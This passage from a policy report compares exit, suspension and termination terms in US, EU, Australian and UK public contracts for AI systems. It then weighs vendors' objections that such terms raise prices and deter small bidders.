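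Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses, including terms on record-keeping and human oversight. Like the EU clauses, they bind a vendor only if the buyer includes them in the contract. The British template has the fullest exit terms, but central government departments follow it as a matter of policy, and it binds a supplier only after the supplier signs.

| Text | Most useful exit term | Who is bound |
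|---|---|---|
| OMB, April 2025 | Testing access and protection against dependence on one vendor | Most federal agencies buying AI |
| OMB, December 2025 | Requirements that support termination for default | Federal agencies buying LLMs |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Suspension at any time, and some shutdown costs charged to the vendor | Parties to contracts that include it |
| EU AI Act | Duty to suspend a dangerous high-risk system | Organisations using such systems, once the duty applies |
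| EU model clauses | Audits and rights over data sets | Parties that adopt them |
| Australian model clauses | Records of how AI was used | Parties that adopt them |
| UK Model Services Contract | Exit plan, transition help and capped termination payments | Parties that sign it |

None of these texts requires an authority to write to everyone whose past decision may be wrong. Claimants have to rely on other legislation, a court or the agency's goodwill for such notice.

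### Higher prices and fewer small bidders

Vendors object that exit terms make public contracts more expensive and drive companies away. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of GSA's changes but warned that parts of the final clause could still "hamper technology companies" from entering the public market. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked for a phased introduction and a lighter compliance burden. Small firms have the strongest case, because legal fees and bond premiums take up a larger share of a small contract.

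Some of the objections led to better terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that bidders could not estimate their risk because the June draft left the limit on decommissioning costs blank. It asked for a standard limit and a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a violation. GSA then set the limit at 25 per cent. With a known maximum, a company can price the risk instead of adding a large margin or declining to bid.

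The coalition also argued that a firm adapting someone else's model should not pay for behaviour it cannot control. But if the firm does not pay, the public will, unless the developer agrees to. A reasonable division is to hold the firm responsible for its own configuration and for choosing a supplier that accepts responsibility for the model.

The objection about price is correct, but leaving out exit terms does not remove the cost of an exit. In the four-year example, the vendor charged more when the contract offered no termination payment, and a declining payment made the contract safer for a small firm. The customer saves most by matching the terms to the risk. A six-month pilot of a tool for drafting letters needs little more than a tested data export and a short notice period. A system that decides whether people can pay their rent needs the full set of exit terms. If no vendor will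 accept those terms at a price the agency can afford, the agency will know before launch that it cannot afford to make the system compulsory.
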